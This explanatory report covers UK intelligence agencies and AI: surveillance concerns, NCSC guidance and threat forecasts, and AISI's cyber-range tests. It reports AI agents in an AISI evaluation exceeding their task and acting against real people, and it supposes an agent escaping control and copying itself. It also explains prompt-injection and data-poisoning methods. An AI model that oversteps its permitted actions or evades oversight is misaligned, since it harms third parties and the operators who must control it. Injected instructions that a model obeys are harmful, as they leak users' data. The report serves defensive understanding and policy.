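In its investigation *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, published on 3 November 2026, Privacy International argues that AI gives agencies a reason to collect more data, because software can process what analysts would never have time to read. Combining sources can also turn innocuous facts into a detailed picture of someone's life. The group fears that agencies will move from investigating known threats to predicting unknown ones, which it compares to moving from spearfishing to trawling. Errors and bias could then put innocent people under suspicion, with little chance of finding out why.

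Privacy International is less certain about what the agencies do. Their work is secret, and freedom of information requests to them are not an option. In the summary of *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, the group acknowledges that it had to rely on "limited public information, and assumptions" based on other countries' practices and the abilities of AI tools. It also drew inferences from British policing. Its list of likely uses, from translation to profiling, is plausible, but it is weak evidence that GCHQ has any particular system.

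Privacy International's legal criticism is stronger because it does not depend on these guesses. It argues that national security exemptions weaken the protections in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act does not deal properly with systems that learn and retain information. The 2024 rules, for example, govern how long an agency may keep and examine a dataset, but do not mention the models it trains on that dataset. An agency could therefore delete the data when its authorisation ends and keep using a model trained on it.

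Anderson, who had sided with the agencies on the lighter rules, wrote in 2023 that the law might have to focus less on how agencies acquire bulk data and more on how they use it, including with AI. He wrote that it might also have to protect people from unfair or discriminatory models, as well as from invasions of privacy. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the wider law on AI "patchy and confused", though it was not writing specifically about the intelligence agencies.

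Privacy International wants the law to prohibit some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. A ban on automated decisions based on predictions about individuals might change little for GCHQ, because the agency has already promised that a human analyst will make those decisions. A ban on all automated decisions would be harder to defend, since it could stop a firewall from blocking an attack.

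GCHQ's assurance that it assesses both training and use, subject to IPCO's audit, dates from 2021, so it is not a response to this investigation. If GCHQ does this carefully, the charge that training escapes scrutiny altogether is wrong. But the judge who approves a dataset under the 2024 rules does not review its necessity or proportionality, so much depends on IPCO's later inspections.

Anderson cited an IPCO annual report that found that GCHQ and MI5 had complied satisfactorily with the rules on bulk personal datasets, including review and deletion, but criticised MI6 for failing to delete some old files. The findings on GCHQ are reassuring but limited, because checking whether an agency has deleted a file is much easier than establishing what a model has retained from it.

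Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, said at the 2025 CETaS launch that AI could allow investigations to cover far more people than before, which raised concerns about privacy and proportionality. Anderson had suggested that overseers might need their own AI to keep up with the agencies. He also suggested considering a larger role for the Information Commissioner's Office, which has particular expertise in data processing and AI.

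## The NCSC's work on AI security and its links with the AI Security Institute

Most of GCHQ's protective work on AI falls to the NCSC. The NCSC helps organisations defend the AI systems they use, such as an assistant with access to a company's files. It also helps defend against attackers who use AI to break into computers, a threat even to a hospital that has never bought an AI product.

### Attacks on AI systems

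In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, an attacker could email a hospital manager who uses an AI assistant to summarise incoming messages. In white text on a white background, the attacker could instruct the assistant to find any passwords in the inbox and forward them to an outside address. The assistant may follow this instruction without the manager ever seeing it.

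In indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves an instruction where the AI system will come across it, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker types it into the system. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, listed both among the techniques that could already give attackers a way through an AI system and into the wider network.

The damage an injected instruction can do depends mainly on the system's permissions. A chatbot that only answers questions may produce an embarrassing reply, while an agent that can send email and change files may leak a patient's records. No known filter catches every injected instruction, so it is sensible to give the system few permissions and have a person confirm any serious step. These precautions limit agents, which are useful largely because they work unsupervised. The defensive agents in GCHQ's Cyber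 Shield plan would also be vulnerable to injected instructions if they read files and logs that attackers can write to.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. Someone who gained access to the training data for an email filter could take a few hundred harmful messages, add the same odd phrase to each and label them harmless. The finished filter would probably pass its tests, because the test messages would not contain the phrase, but it might let through any harmful email that did. Large language models learn partly from public web pages, so an attacker may not need to break in. Poisoning is hard to undo, since the developer may have to find the bad examples and train the model again.

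The NCSC's best-known advice on these problems is *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, from November 2023. It wrote the guidelines with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and agencies from 18 countries, including all the G7 members, endorsed them. The guidelines cover four stages. At the design stage, developers should work out who might attack the system and what would happen if they succeeded. During development, they should check their suppliers and keep records of their data and models, which is the main protection against poisoning. At deployment, they should protect the model and the computers it runs on, and have a plan for incidents. Once the system is in operation, its owners should monitor its inputs and behaviour, and manage updates carefully.

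The NCSC only advises, so a company that ignores the guidelines breaks no law, although data protection law separately requires it to keep personal data secure. Advice may not be enough, since the NCSC warned in 2025 that developers racing to release the leading model might put speed ahead of security.

### Three forecasts of AI-assisted attacks

The NCSC has published three assessments of how attackers will use AI. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024. The second, published in May 2025, discusses prompt injection. The third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, followed in autumn 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources to produce these assessments.

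NCSC analysts express probability in set phrases from a scale shared across the British intelligence profession. "Almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, "likely" 55% to 75%, a "realistic possibility" 40% to 50% and "unlikely" 25% to 35%.

The NCSC also made some of its 2028 forecasts elsewhere. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, gave the forecast about old technology in a lecture described in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Others come from the NCSC's annual review, which Constantin (2026) summarised for The Next Web in *NCSC annual review*.

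| | January 2024 | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Two years | To 2027 | To 2028 |
| General threat | More attacks, with greater impact: almost certain | More frequent and intense threats: almost certain | Routine use of AI in cyber operations by China, Russia and other states: highly likely |
| Software flaws | Some help with finding and exploiting flaws: likely | Better exploitation of known flaws: almost certain | Exploitation of known flaws in old technology, at scale across critical infrastructure: likely |
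| Most serious uses | More advanced uses before 2025: unlikely | Fully automated advanced attacks: unlikely | Ransomware attack on critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware: highly likely |

In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mostly with deception. Novice criminals would gain the most, because AI could write convincing phishing emails without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away. The NCSC predicted little or no improvement in "lateral movement", or spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. It also assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI, and said this assumption should stay under review.

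By 2025 the NCSC had turned its attention to software flaws. It thought the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit them. The time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shorten it further. AI would help defenders too, but the NCSC saw only a "remote chance", 5% at most, that everyone would have access to it for defence by 2027. It therefore expected a growing divide between organisations that kept up and a large number that did not.

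The 2026 forecasts are more alarming, though some would be easy to fulfil. A single ransomware attack on a water company, using malware with some AI component, would fulfil the forecast about critical infrastructure. The forecast about old technology describes something much worse, because the attacks would be at scale and owners often cannot update the equipment. The NCSC was less confident of that forecast.

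### How the earlier forecasts turned out

The 2024 assessment was right about the direction of change. In its annual review later that year, the NCSC (2024) wrote that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. This is weak confirmation, because the NCSC was evaluating its own forecast after only a few months.

The NCSC's prediction that attackers would improve old methods instead of inventing new ones has better support. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. According to Constantin, most successful attacks still relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials or tricking people. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reported Horne's argument that AI had made it possible to find and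 exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale, but had not created new ways to attack.

AI has become better at finding software flaws. WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model reportedly helped to identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, compared with 22 in an earlier test with a Claude Opus model. In November Horne said that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the operating system's core in a month. But Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. Defenders may be fixing the flaws in time, or attackers may be slower to adopt the tools. Horne expected the attacks to come and warned of an unprecedented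 rise in incidents within months.

### The December 2026 network test

The NCSC's forecast about automation has held up worst. In May 2025 it thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027, and wrote that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, published results that make this forecast look too cautious.

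AISI runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it said that no model had completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended company until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. Its newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research. The network has many of the recommended defences, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps.

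Two OpenAI models solved it, and a third failed every attempt. The times and costs come from The Next Web's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026):

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of a technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

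The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using them for hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* lists further limits. No security team was watching the network or responding. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Because of a setup error, the models could also reach more of the internal network from the start than AISI had planned, though they still had to work without login details.

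AISI said the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access in a live network, but described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". The findings supported OpenAI's decision to put both models in its "Critical" category for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

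The test does not strictly refute the 2025 forecast. The NCSC was writing about advanced attacks by real adversaries, "unlikely" allowed for about a one in three chance, and an undefended simulation is easier to attack than a real organisation with security staff on duty. But the claim that skilled people would have to stay involved now looks wrong for a large part of the work. The 2024 forecast about lateral movement held up better, because no model completed even the easier network within the two years it covered.

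The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but companies would have to be monitoring their networks to notice them. The NCSC also expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027, and AI companies' safeguards will offer little protection then, because users can remove them.

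According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now wants organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and to take offline any old system they cannot update or monitor. It added that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier, which would include its own, is probably out of date.

### What the NCSC and the institute do together

The government set up AISI after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and called it the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is separate from GCHQ. According to Eastern Eye, it tests models with the cooperation of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but does not approve or ban them. The NCSC advises organisations such as hospitals and power companies on how to respond to the capabilities AISI finds.

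AISI publicly names the NCSC as a partner, along with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. AISI built its harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that the two published a joint blog post in March 2026 on how defenders can use AI, for instance to reduce the number of ways into a network.

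They have also tested AI on the government's own systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), leads this work. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) describes it and notes that simulations give only a limited understanding of how models perform. AISI worked on the centre's case study and spent two weeks using AI to look for configuration errors in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems.

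The NCSC has also helped to protect AISI from the models it tests. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they used it against real targets. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that, with the NCSC's support, it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it was able to resume most evaluations.

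That incident was one of several in which agents being tested, at AISI and elsewhere, did things their operators had not intended, and the government began to plan for more serious incidents. On 12 October it announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The NCSC and AISI are working out how the country should respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. For example, an agent that escapes its operator's control might copy itself between companies in an afternoon, before anyone had agreed which organisation was in charge of the response.

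The government also promised to extend the use of AI in its own cyber defence, after two pilots helped identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. It will explore whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as hospitals and utilities, should cover the risk of AI systems evading human oversight. It is also considering how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. In October, the government had yet to work out the details of these plans with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to comply. Compulsory reporting would place a legal duty on organisations in an area where the NCSC has so far mostly offered advice.

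### Does the relationship narrow the institute's work?

AISI's staff include AI researchers from leading companies and universities, but a realistic test of a model's hacking ability also needs people who know how attackers behave and which defences real organisations use. The NCSC has that knowledge from handling incidents, and some of it is secret. Without the NCSC's help, AISI might build test networks that are too easy to hack and cause unnecessary alarm, or miss the techniques that matter most.

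The danger is that AISI will come to share a security agency's view of which risks matter. The NCSC focuses on hostile states, criminals and critical infrastructure. It has much less reason to consider whether a chatbot gives poor medical advice or an employer's software treats applicants unfairly. Cyber tests also produce clear results, such as whether a model took over a network, and ministers can act on them quickly. With limited staff, AISI could gradually shift towards such work without anyone deciding that it should.

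GCHQ protects British targets but, unlike AISI, also hacks foreign ones, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it as a tool. Test reports and joint blog posts are public, but any exchange of classified information is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it runs in one direction or both.

There is little evidence so far that AISI has narrowed its work. AISI says its staff include specialists in biology and the social sciences, and it lists among its research a study of the tasks people give to AI agents, based on 177,000 agent tools. The case for working closely with the NCSC on cyber security is strong, particularly since AISI needed help to contain its own tests. A fairer measure of the wider concern would be how AISI divides its staff and money between cyber security and everything else, and whether that changes as the joint work on agent incidents grows.
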